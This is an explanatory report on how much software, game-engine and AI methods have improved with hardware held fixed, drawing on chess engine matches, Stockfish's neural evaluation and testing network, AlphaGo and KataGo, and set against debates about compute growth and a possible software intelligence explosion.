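# Historical evidence of AI and software progress with hardware held fixed

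## What it means to hold hardware fixed

Software gets more done over the years because computers become faster and cheaper and because programmers find better methods. Research that holds hardware fixed tries to isolate the contribution of better methods. The evidence ranges from chess programs and industrial optimisation software, with records that go back decades, to the large neural networks behind today's AI systems.

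At present, compute (computation, and the machines that supply it) is growing at the same time as software is improving. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) puts the AI company's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calls it unclear whether compute will keep growing at current rates through 2030. A shortage of chips or electricity, or a new law, could stop that growth, and further progress would then have to come from software.

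Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesised acceleration in which AI improves AI software ever faster on a fixed stock of hardware, depend on how fast software can improve without more hardware. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a loop in which AI systems take over all of AI research and find better designs, data and training methods. The improved systems then do the next round of research faster, without needing new chip factories. Progress could still slow because the easy discoveries are made first and a fixed stock of machines limits how many experiments can run at once. Forethought thinks the loop could plausibly overcome these limits. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) leans against an explosion but doesn't rule one out. Both papers rely on past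 rates of software improvement, nearly all of which come from years when hardware was growing fast.

### Running, training and research compute

"The same hardware" is ambiguous, because a modern program draws on computation at three points in its life.

Running compute, which AI researchers also call inference compute, is the computation a finished program or model uses to do its task, such as choosing a chess move or answering a chatbot user's question. Training compute is the computation used to produce one finished model from data or from games the program plays against itself. A neural network starts as a set of arbitrary numbers, and training adjusts them step by step until the network performs well. A program that people write by hand needs no training compute. Research compute is the computation developers use for experiments and tests as they look for improvements, including tests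 of variants that fail.

In a hypothetical example, a small firm sells a program that plans delivery routes. Since 2015, one customer has run each new version on the same office computer, allowing one minute per plan. The routes were 10 per cent longer than the best possible in 2015 and 2 per cent longer in 2025. Only the software changed. The firm used 1,000 machine-hours to develop the 2015 version, all for testing changes to hand-written rules. The 2025 version contains a small neural network. Training the released version took 10,000 machine-hours, and the experiments that led to it took another 90,000. The compute used to run the program stayed constant, while the compute used to develop it grew a hundredfold.

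For the customer, this is clearly software progress on a fixed machine. A forecaster may also want to know what the firm would have achieved if it had been limited to 1,000 machine-hours a year throughout, which the customer's records don't show. The programmers might have found most of the same improvements a few years later by thinking harder about fewer tests, or they might have got stuck in 2018.

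In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) counted only the compute used in the final training run. They note that architecture search, in which a computer tries out many network designs, widens the gap between that figure and the total compute used in development. Much of the improvement in the most efficient network in their study seems to have come from such a search.

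Research compute is also hard to cut because small tests can mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

The contribution of research compute is still disputed. The evaluation group METR, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, estimated how much AI has sped up research at that company. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reports that METR attributed 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI itself, and argues that this share falls below half after accounting for the extra research compute that Anthropic would have had reason to add. Outsiders can seldom settle such disputes, because labs rarely publish how they divide their compute among the three uses. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the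 pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes to report compute allocation for this sort of reason.

### Algorithmic progress and its units

Algorithmic progress can mean needing less compute to reach a given level of performance, or getting better performance from the same amount of compute. The term usually includes improvements in training data as well as in algorithms.

Hernandez and Brown measured how much less compute later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. If an old chess program instead plays a new one on the same machine, with equal time for each, the result shows how much performance has improved with the same compute.

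A simple model connects the two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write a model's capability as

C = k log F + b

where F is training compute, k is the return on multiplying it, and b is the quality of the methods. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute adds one point of capability, and that a new method adds half a point at any budget. A team with the old method could get the same half point by using √10, or about 3.2, times as much compute. So "half a point more for the same compute" and "3.2 times less compute for the same score" describe one improvement.

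If a tenfold increase in compute adds only a tenth of a point, the same 3.2-fold saving is worth a twentieth of a point. A large efficiency gain can therefore produce a barely noticeable gain in capability, which is why Ho and colleagues regard the rise in capability at a fixed budget as especially important for the debate about a software intelligence explosion. Converting savings into points this way also assumes that k stays the same, but some new methods change k and save proportionally more compute in larger training runs.

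The factor of 3.2 is a compute-equivalent gain, meaning that the old method needs 3.2 times as much compute to match the new one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain at compute C as f(C), where the old method reaches some performance with compute C and the new method reaches the same performance with C/f(C). For example, if the old method needs 3 × 10²⁰ operations and the new one needs 10²⁰, the gain is 3.

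Estimates of software progress depend on the scale at which it is measured. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, a short essay, compares two procedures that people often treat as one. An analyst can ask how much less compute the methods of 2024 need to match the results of 2020, or how much more the methods of 2020 would need to match the results of 2024. The answers agree if the gain is the same at every scale, but may otherwise differ widely. Estimates also depend on the metric. The essay points out that language models' error in predicting text fell fairly steadily, while the length of text they could take in grew slowly until about 2022 and then rose sharply. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that prediction error, or "loss", measured after the first stage of training is unaffected by the later stage, in which models learn,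 among other things, to solve science problems and write code.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a stated baseline. Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in efficiency to estimate a 7.5-million-fold growth in effective compute. They call the estimate speculative, and it applies a gain from modest image classifiers to the largest systems of the day. With hardware held fixed, only the 25-fold gain would remain, assuming researchers could have found the same improvements without the larger machines.

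An effective compute figure is meaningless without a baseline. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives "4× effective compute relative to GPT-4 test loss" as an example of a complete statement. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute but acknowledges that the measure obscures some details, including whether the software gains were larger for small systems than for large ones.

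### Converting rates

Authors report the same trend as a total gain, an annual factor or a halving time. If the compute needed for some result falls by a factor G over T years at a steady pace, then

annual factor = G^(1/T)

halving time = T / log₂ G

A 32-fold fall over 8 years is five halvings, since 2⁵ = 32. The halving time is 8/5 = 1.6 years, or about 19 months, and the annual factor is 32^(1/8), or about 1.54. Dividing 32 by 8 to get a fourfold annual gain is a natural mistake, but it greatly overstates the rate, since a fourfold annual gain compounds to 65,536-fold over 8 years. A threefold annual gain means a halving time of about seven and a half months, and a tenfold annual gain means about three and a half months.

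The formulas assume a steady pace of progress, so they give absurd results over short intervals. Ho and colleagues mention that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold reduction were repeated every month, it would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, in a year. But the gap arose simply because two companies used different amounts of compute to train similar models.

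### Operations and seconds

Hernandez and Brown counted floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications that make up training. Others time a program on a given machine, which can give a different result. If a programmer rearranges a calculation so that the chip sits idle half as often, the program may finish much sooner with the same number of operations. Conversely, a method that needs fewer operations may run no faster if it arranges them in a pattern that the chip handles badly.

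Hernandez and Brown warn that their figures leave out gains from using chips more fully and from calculating with less precise numbers. Operation counts can be compared across machines of different years, unlike wall-clock times. Prices reflect still more factors. For one standard of image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found a tenfold fall in training operations, while entrants in a public contest called DawnBench had cut the dollar cost 184-fold, helped by better chips and cheaper cloud computing.

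When hardware is capped, running time is often a more faithful measure of software progress than the number of operations, because the owner of a fixed machine benefits from any software change that makes it finish sooner. A fixed number of operations is a weaker restriction than it sounds, since a lab could buy faster chips every year and still stay within the limit.

### Catch-up and frontier progress

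Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to match an existing capability. Frontier progress is how much better methods raise the best capability attainable with a given amount of compute. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, explains why catch-up progress is much easier to measure. An analyst notes when a model first reached a given test score, then looks for later models that reached it with less training compute.

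Measuring frontier progress means comparing new methods with a scale-up of old ones that never happened. To say how much better the methods of 2018 were than those of 2012, Hernandez and Brown imagine scaling up the 2012 models, with no other improvements, until they perform as well as the 2018 models. Scher remarks that if someone had done this, later analysts would be measuring catch-up from that point. Researchers usually estimate the missing result by training small models with the old method at several sizes and extrapolating the curve.

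There are good reasons to expect the two rates to differ. Imitators know that a capability is achievable, and often roughly how to achieve it. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities while using 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. The 3 per cent does not include the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability, but a lab whose best model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train cannot use it to surpass that model with the same amount of compute.

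Catch-up figures can also understate what better methods achieve. Hernandez and Brown argue that the largest savings often come before a capability first appears. They suggest that scaling up DQN, an early game-learning network, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times more compute than AlphaGo needed. A catch-up record that begins with AlphaGo omits that saving.

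Under a cap on compute, existing abilities might spread to ever smaller machines while the best systems hardly improved. That would still trouble regulators. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain AI, warns that limits on training compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model.

### What each kind of evidence holds fixed

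In the table, "free" means that the compute could grow from year to year.

| Kind of evidence | Running compute | Training compute | Research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old and new game programs replayed on one machine | fixed | free, where the program has a trained part | free |
| Solvers and other classical algorithms timed on one machine | fixed | none used | free |
| Statistical estimates of training efficiency | free | allowed for by calculation | free |
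| Controlled training experiments | free | fixed or matched | free |
| Contests on a fixed machine or budget | depends on the rules | fixed machine or budget | free |
| AI models run on an unchanged computer | fixed | free | free |
| AI labs under chip restrictions | restricted, not fixed | restricted, not fixed | restricted, not fixed |

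## Chess engines replayed on old and new machines

Chess comes closest to a laboratory test of software progress. The rules stay the same, many old chess programs ("engines") still run, and two engines can play thousands of games overnight on the same computer.

Testers report playing strength on the Elo scale, which turns a difference in rating into an expected score. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, gives a formula equivalent to

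p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400))

where x is the player's rating minus the opponent's and p is the share of the points the player can expect, with a win worth one point and a draw half a point. A lead of 200 points predicts a score just under 76 per cent, and a lead of 400 about 91 per cent. The formula also works backwards. An engine that takes five points out of six has performed 400 × log₁₀ 5, or about 280 points, better than its opponent. Only differences have any meaning on this scale. If every engine moved to a computer ten times faster, their ratings could all stay the same.

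The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), one of two enthusiast groups that keep long-running rating lists, plays programs against one another on standard hardware but occasionally changes that hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds regular progress on the SSDF list from 1984 to 2018, except for a jump in 2008 worth about four years of normal gains. That year, the association moved some programs to a much faster computer just as a strong new engine, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Katja Grace's 2013 report on algorithmic progress concluded that both the faster computer and the new engine had raised the ratings.

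Testers for the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) own different computers, so they scale thinking time to match one reference processor, an Intel i7-4770K, as Banks (2026) explains in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*. Rating gaps between old and new engines on these lists therefore reflect differences in software. In *Progress over the last 18 years*, a forum post from December 2024, Banks compared Spike 1.1, which won CCRL's first amateur championship in 2006, with Stockfish 17, then the latest version of a free engine developed by volunteers. With each engine running on a single processor core, Stockfish was rated 950 points higher, a gain of about 53 points a year. At that gap, Spike would be expected to score less than half a point in a hundred games against Stockfish.

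### How better search saves compute

A chess engine has two main parts. The search looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and the evaluation scores how good each position it reaches looks. Most positions offer 30 to 40 legal moves, so examining every move one ply further ahead (one move by one side) would multiply the work by 30 or 40. Alpha-beta search, an old technique, drops a move once it has found a reply that refutes it. Regan estimates that this technique alone reduces the multiplier to about six. Later engines searched unpromising moves less deeply than promising ones, which brought the multiplier below two.

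If each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by six, an engine with time to look at a million positions gets not quite 8 plies deep. With a multiplier of two, it gets about 20. At 5 plies the second engine does 3⁵, or 243, times less work than the first, and at 10 plies it does about 59,000 times less. The example overstates the newer method's advantage, because a selective search misses things that a thorough one would find. But it shows how a better algorithm can save more compute on a bigger machine, which makes the improvement scale-dependent.

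### Christiano's two matches

Because of this, there is more than one answer to how much chess software has improved. The AI researcher Paul Christiano wanted to know how easily software improves, as a guide to what would happen if AI took over AI research. His *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) attributes progress in chess to better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. The first two are easy to separate with public data. To isolate the third, he offered up to $10,000 for a clean version of a two-match experiment.

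One test runs the old engine on a computer of its own day and measures how little compute the new engine needs to beat it. A second test runs the new engine on modern hardware and measures how much compute the old engine needs to keep up. In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new engine wins with 1 per cent of the old hardware, while the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware. Software would then have improved 100-fold at the task the old programmers were working on, and the remaining factor of 100 would be adaptation to larger machines. Most published measures fall between the results of these two tests. The first test may still understate software progress, since few people keep improving engines for obsolete computers.

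Christiano also wanted to control for memory and for knowledge that large computers had produced in advance. For example, endgame tables list the perfect move in every position with only a few pieces left, so an engine that consults them benefits from computation done earlier on other machines. The tables for seven pieces take up 140 terabytes.

One reader objected that choosing chess for its long, smooth record selects for slow and steady progress, because a problem has such a record only if nobody solved it quickly. In some other fields a single paper has cut the compute needed by many orders of magnitude, while in others hardly anything has improved except the hardware. Christiano replied to a similar doubt that evidence from several domains would still be informative about the next one. That seems right, but chess is only one of the several domains he would need.

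### The hippke experiments

A researcher who writes as hippke had already run something close to the first match. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) starts from Stockfish 8, one of the strongest engines without a neural network, which had a rating of about 3,400 on hardware of the time. In 10,000 simulated games, Stockfish played slowed-down copies of itself and a series of older engines. To vary the speed, hippke limited how many positions Stockfish could examine, then used old benchmarks to match each speed to a year.

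At the speed of a 1997 PC, Stockfish 8 still had an Elo rating of about 3,000. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, that year. Stockfish fell to Kasparov's level, about 2,850, only at the speed of a 100 MHz desktop processor from 1994. hippke estimates that the modern algorithms are worth slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. The advantage shrinks on even slower machines.

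The comparison with Kasparov is loose because games between computers do not connect to the human rating system, as Regan points out. The memory, which hippke kept constant, is also unrealistic for very old machines. A repeat in 2021 gave somewhat different numbers but the same general picture.

In the second match, for *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke ran Rebel 6 against a current Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel 6, from a line of engines that had won the world computer championship in 1992, lost all 1,000 games. The engines' published ratings were 1,129 points apart, with Rebel's based on its play on a 1990s PC. The Elo formula predicts that an engine rated that much lower will score about 1.5 points per 1,000 games, so a score of zero shows only that the gap is very large.

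hippke therefore turned to two versions of Stockfish that were close enough to compare, version 3 from 2013 and version 13 from 2021. A good processor for under $1,000 could examine 10 million positions a second in 2013 and 78 million in 2021, an improvement of about eight times. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute as Stockfish 13 to play level with it (the uncertainty runs from 30 to 35). Giving it eight times as much closed 189 points of the gap.

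hippke estimated hardware's share of the progress by dividing those 189 points by the whole rating gap between the versions. The gap was 379 points in the ratings from CCRL, which tests each engine against many others, so hardware and software each account for 50 per cent. It was 631 points in the Stockfish team's own tests, in which new versions play old ones, so hardware accounts for 30 per cent and software for 70 per cent. hippke therefore concluded that software explains 50 to 70 per cent of the progress.

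The larger gap is less trustworthy. Self-play inflates rating differences, since a small improvement decides more games between near-identical engines than between unlike ones. The larger gap also fits badly with the 32-fold result. A factor of 32 is five doublings, so if the first three brought 189 points, the last two would have to bring 442, although later doublings normally bring less than earlier ones. Even the 379-point gap would require 190 points from the last two.

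The division is also questionable because both gaps come from engines playing on equal hardware. They therefore measure software alone, and the gain from faster processors has to be added to them. On that basis, software contributed 379 of 568 points, or 67 per cent, and the larger gap raises its share to 77 per cent. Measuring both contributions in compute avoids having to choose a gap. Software was worth five doublings of compute and hardware three, so software supplied five-eighths of the total. Five doublings over eight years is a 32-fold saving, which means the compute needed for the same playing strength halved about every 19 months.

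These were all blitz games, lasting 30 seconds or less. hippke expected longer games to give similar results but did not test them.

### Matches with a handicap

Other enthusiasts have avoided Rebel's problem, where the new engine wins every game, by giving the new engine less time until the old one has a chance.

Two strong players, one of them a grandmaster, had claimed that ten years of progress in chess engines came entirely from faster computers. In an early test of this claim, Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, ran a then-current engine on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a top engine from 2006, on a desktop computer about 50 times faster. The smartphone won four games and drew two. The match had only six games because Silver had to enter the moves by hand, and readers complained that software from 2006 could not make full use of a 2014 processor. The margin was still large for an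 engine on such slow hardware.

Roman Zhukov reported a match in *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* (2020) that is stronger evidence, because both engines ran on the same processor core. Fruit 2.1, a leading engine from 2005, had 140 minutes for a game plus 40 seconds per move. A version of Stockfish from April 2020 had about a thousandth as much time, 8 seconds plus 0.04 seconds per move. Stockfish won 52 games, drew 37 and lost 11. Fruit examined about 275 million positions per move, and Stockfish about 187,000. A computer could examine 187,000 positions in three minutes by searching about 1,000 a second, which is not far above the 700 a second that a chess program managed on a supercomputer in 1975.

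This comes close to Christiano's first match. Fruit had at least as much compute as it would have had in a serious game in 2005, and Stockfish had far less than its programmers design for, so adaptation to bigger machines can't explain the thousandfold saving. A saving of that size over 15 years implies that the compute needed for the same strength halved every 18 months or less, since Stockfish won comfortably. That is close to hippke's 19 months, though one pair of engines and 100 games are too little evidence to establish a rate.

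The same method works on newer engines. In *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, a forum thread from 2026, Kovaci gave Stockfish 18 a hundredth of the time of Houdini 6.03, a top engine from before this kind of program used neural networks. Stockfish scored 65.5 out of 100 on one core of an ordinary PC. Another member objected that Houdini 6 was an illegal, modified copy of Stockfish, so the match would be between related engines. But Kovaci also ran a larger tournament in which Houdini played 20 modern engines at the same odds and scored 49.7 per cent over 720 games. Modern engines in general can therefore match Houdini with about a hundredth of its time, and the best of them do better.

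### Falling returns to search

Extra compute helps a weak player more than a strong one. Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, tested this around 1980 by playing it against copies of itself that looked further ahead. According to Regan, each extra ply brought about 200 points at first, but a later experiment by Thompson and Joe Condon found diminishing returns beyond a depth of seven. *Houdini 3 Elo Scaling at 2× Nodes* (Laskos, 2013) measured the same effect in a much stronger engine by doubling the number of positions it could examine per move:

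| Positions per move | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 |
| 1,024,000 to 2,048,000 | 93 |
| 2,048,000 to 4,096,000 | 79 |

The gains shrink partly because playing strength in chess has an upper limit. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Regan reasons that if today's best engine could draw some fixed share of its games against any opponent, no opponent could be rated more than a certain number of points above it. An engine that drew half its games against a perfect player and lost the rest would score 25 per cent, which would put it only 191 points below that player.

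A given rating gain therefore corresponds to more compute at the top of the scale. In the Houdini table, a gain of 79 points takes a full doubling in the last row but only about a quarter of a doubling in the first. This affects how recent results should be interpreted, because their ratings and compute savings seem inconsistent.

Stockfish 14 led CCRL's blitz list in July 2021 with 3,745 points. Stockfish 17.1 led it in May 2026 with 3,792, according to CCRL (2026). That rise of 47 points in nearly five years is smaller than the earlier average rise for a single year. The comparison is rough, because CCRL recalculates all its ratings as new results come in. For example, on its list for Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting position, Stockfish 18 went from 4,103 points in February 2026 to 4,093 in September, though the program had not changed.

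The Stockfish project's own efficiency figure shows no such slowdown. The project says that upgrading from version 14 to version 17 could let someone analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality. The two releases are about three years apart, so compute needs halved about every 15 months. The project also reports steady gains in playing strength, with Stockfish 18 up to 46 points ahead of version 17, and Stockfish 19, from September 2026, up to 44 points ahead of version 18. These gains were measured in self-play and are probably inflated. Even so, the compute an engine needs for the same quality of play can keep falling while its best play on a fixed machine improves only slowly.

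### A neural network in the engine

Until 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula that chess experts had written by hand and tuned through testing. On 6 August 2020, the developers added a small neural network as an alternative. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, they trained it on the engine's own evaluations of millions of positions, each searched to moderate depth. The design came from shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. The network runs well on an ordinary processor because each move changes only a small part of the position, so the engine can update part of the calculation instead of repeating all of it.

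The network roughly halved the number of positions Stockfish could examine per second, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, yet the engine became stronger. The developers' notes, reprinted in the blog post *Stockfish* (2020), record a gain of 93 points, with a margin of error of about 2, over 60,000 games on a single processor thread. By August 2023, when the team deleted the hand-written formula, the formula was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to *SF wiki exploration*.

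For someone who kept the same computer, this was an unusually large software improvement. But it changed what a match on that computer measures, because Stockfish now had a part that needed training. The networks in version 18 could draw on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a larger neural network, and those in version 19 could draw on hundreds of billions. The time limit in a chess game doesn't include the computation used to evaluate those positions.

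Christiano asked testers to leave out learned knowledge of this kind if it took more compute than the old programmers could have afforded, and suggested using a Stockfish from before August 2020. Zhukov's match and hippke's work with Stockfish 8 meet that condition, but hippke's comparison of versions 3 and 13 does not, so some of its 32-fold saving comes from training compute that no one has counted.

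Neural networks are also less suited to old hardware. hippke found that Leela Chess Zero reached about 3,000 points on a 200 MHz Pentium, while Stockfish 8 reached that level with half as much compute. Some older machines could not run Leela, depending on the size of the network.

### Fishtest

Even the older, hand-written Stockfish depended heavily on computation done outside the game. When a programmer proposes a change, the project tests it on Fishtest, a network of volunteers' computers. The changed engine plays the current one in very fast games, typically with 10 seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move, and then in games six times longer. The project accepts the change only if the results show a likely gain.

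Most gains are tiny. According to notes from the Stockfish wiki, reprinted in *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023), making the engine 1 per cent faster adds 2.1 points in the short games and 1.4 in the longer ones. A speed-up of 0.24 per cent, which adds half a point, has an even chance of passing the short-game test.

Detecting a difference of half a point would take about a million games. In the test of the neural network, 60,000 games left a margin of error of about 2 points, and because the margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of games, cutting it to half a point would take 16 times as many. A 60-move game that uses all the available time lasts 32 seconds, so 60,000 of them would occupy one processor core for 22 days, and a million would occupy it for more than a year. A programmer working alone in the 1990s could not have tested hundreds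 of changes this way and would have had to rely on judgement.

These comparisons fixed the machine the engines played on, but not the computing power used to test them during development. Members of a chess programming forum debated what this implies in *The future of computer chess* (2025), a thread begun by Thorsten Czub. Christopher Whittington argued that hardware had enabled most of the software progress, since programmers could not physically have made the improvements earlier. An opponent cited Zhukov's thousandfold handicap as proof of spectacular progress in software, but agreed that hardware had enabled it, through the internet and the ability to run many fast games. They disagreed mainly about what to call this progress. Stockfish's ideas would run on a computer from 2005, but finding out which of them worked took far more computing power than its programmers could have obtained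 that year.

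## Go programs before and after neural networks

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround the most territory. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate that a typical game lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 legal choices per move, compared with about 80 moves and 35 choices in chess. Researchers long believed that Go was too complex for the kind of scoring formula that chess engines used.

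### A stone a year

A weaker Go player can even up a game by starting with extra stones on the board, and amateur ranks are roughly one stone apart. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. Her early evidence includes the Ing Challenge, which until 2000 offered prizes to programs that could beat strong teenage players with smaller and smaller handicaps. The winning handicap fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but at another point it stayed the same for three years. Later ratings come from KGS, a website where programs play people. Zen, one of the best programs, rose by close to one rank a year there from 2009 to 2013.

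Hardware varied in all of these records. Programs on KGS could run on any machine, and their owners tended to use more powerful machines in important competitions. To estimate the effect of hardware, Grace used experiments in which programs played with different amounts of search. Doubling the computation added about 100 Elo points, with diminishing returns, and she concluded that hardware might account for around half of all progress. That estimate may be too high, because Silver and colleagues equate one amateur rank on KGS with about 230 Elo points, so gaining half a rank a year from hardware would take more than one doubling of computing power every year.

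Around 2006, programmers found a way to judge Go positions without a formula. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program plays a position out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves and counts the wins. It stores the results in a tree of possible moves and uses them to choose what to play out next, favoring moves that have done well but occasionally trying neglected ones. According to Silver and colleagues, random playouts alone had reached a weak amateur level, while tree search guided by patterns from expert games reached a strong amateur level. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) calls the method a revolution in game-playing AI.

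The size of the jump is hard to determine from Grace's data. Programs improved by about a stone a year in both the Ing and the KGS records, but the Ing record ends in 2000 and the KGS tournament ratings begin in 2005. David Fotland, who wrote a leading Go program, warned that estimates from before KGS are poor because programs rarely entered human tournaments. Tree search then kept improving. In a 2008 experiment that Grace cites, the top program MoGo needed 64 playouts per move to match a much weaker program using 1,024, a 16-fold reduction in computation if a playout took the same amount in both programs.

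### Networks in place of search

AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, added two neural networks to tree search. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, which narrows the search to a few candidates. The value network estimates who will win, so the search doesn't have to rely on playing every game to the end. The policy network first learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions, then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. The value network learned from another 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game.

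Without search, the policy network won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which simulated 100,000 games for every move. A single evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as playouts that used the policy network, but took 15,000 times less computation. The networks still take a lot of computation to run. The policy network took 3 milliseconds to choose a move, while the simple rule AlphaGo used in its fast playouts took 2 microseconds.

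Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues later compared four versions of AlphaGo at five seconds per move in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. GPUs are graphics processors that also suit neural networks, and TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks.

| Version | Hardware used to play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
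| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which won 60 online games against top players by January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credit this growing efficiency to better hardware and, more recently, to better algorithms. The gain from moving from GPUs to TPUs therefore reflects both, so the twelvefold fall from 48 TPUs to 4 is better evidence about software. DeepMind also trained old and new network designs on the same games and gave each the same thinking time. A newer type of network, borrowed from image recognition, added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added around another 600.

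AlphaGo Zero's network reached 3,055 Elo points without any search, within 100 points of AlphaGo Fan, which used search and ran on 176 GPUs. The network had therefore replaced much of what search contributed in earlier programs, though adding search still raised its rating by more than 2,000 points.

The heavy computation had moved into training. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It began with random moves and trained its network to predict both the moves its search selected and the eventual winner. A better network made the search stronger, which produced better games to learn from. A first version played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and the final one played 29 million in 40 days. At the reported 0.4 seconds per move, and assuming 200 moves per game, just playing the first version's games would have taken one machine 12 years. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*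 lists AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, over ten times as much as any earlier model.

AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used 5,000 TPUs to generate its training games, and it surpassed AlphaGo Lee at Go after eight hours of training. It needed only four TPUs to play. In chess, it examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. This does not mean that AlphaZero used less computation, because Stockfish ran on ordinary processors and each of AlphaZero's evaluations took far more arithmetic.

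### KataGo's cheaper training

Facebook's ELF OpenGo, an open reproduction of this method, trained on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu 2019) reports that KataGo, a program by David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street, passed ELF's final strength after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years. Both projects used the same model of GPU, so faster chips cannot explain the roughly 50-fold reduction. KataGo also did not need more computation during play. It won 246 of 400 games against ELF when both had nine seconds per move on a single GPU. Wu estimates that KataGo used a tenth of the training compute of Leela Zero, a project that relied on volunteers' computers.

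One of Wu's changes addresses a conflict in self-play. Each game yields only one result for learning to judge positions, which favours playing many quick games, but learning to choose moves requires long searches. KataGo searches at length on a random quarter of its turns, searches briefly on the others, and learns move choice only from the long searches. Another change has the network also predict the final score and who will own each point on the board. This gives it more detailed feedback than the result alone, which reveals little about a specific mistake such as misjudging a corner.

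Wu measured each change by removing it and seeing how much more training KataGo then needed to reach the same strength:

| Change | Saving in training |
|---|---|
| Mixing long and short searches | 1.37× |
| Forcing the search to try unusual moves, then removing the failed trials from the training data | 1.25× |
| Giving each part of the network a summary of the whole board | 1.60× |
| Also predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30× |
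| Also predicting ownership and score | 1.65× |
| Supplying Go-specific facts, such as which stones are open to a common capturing sequence, and ending finished games sooner | 1.55× |

Together these multiply to about 9.1. The first four, which use nothing specific to Go, give only 3.6. Wu suspects the true total is higher, because the test runs lasted two days and the benefits of several changes were still growing as training went on. He attributes some of the remaining difference from ELF to engineering.

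The 1.4 GPU-years cover only the main run. Wu's tests of individual changes took ten further runs of about two days each. According to the KataGo project's history, the project had also done a week-long run on up to 35 GPUs, and several of the main ideas came from earlier experiments with professional games. Research therefore added considerably to the compute used, though nobody has published a total.

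KataGo's next major run, which ended in June 2020, learned 1.5 to 2 times more efficiently. Its final 20-block network (a block is a group of layers) was rated 737 points above the 2019 20-block network when both searched the same number of positions. But the new run also used about 13 times as much computation as the 2019 run, training for 157 days, mostly on 46 GPUs. In March 2026, according to KataGo's training site, a contributor trained another strong network mostly on games the project had already published, using a new method of adjusting the network's weights. In Patel's interview *Eric Jang* (2026), Jang, an AI researcher, says that AI-written code and a few thousand dollars of rented compute can now do what once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars. Cheaper chips account for part of that drop in cost.

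### Strength on one processor core

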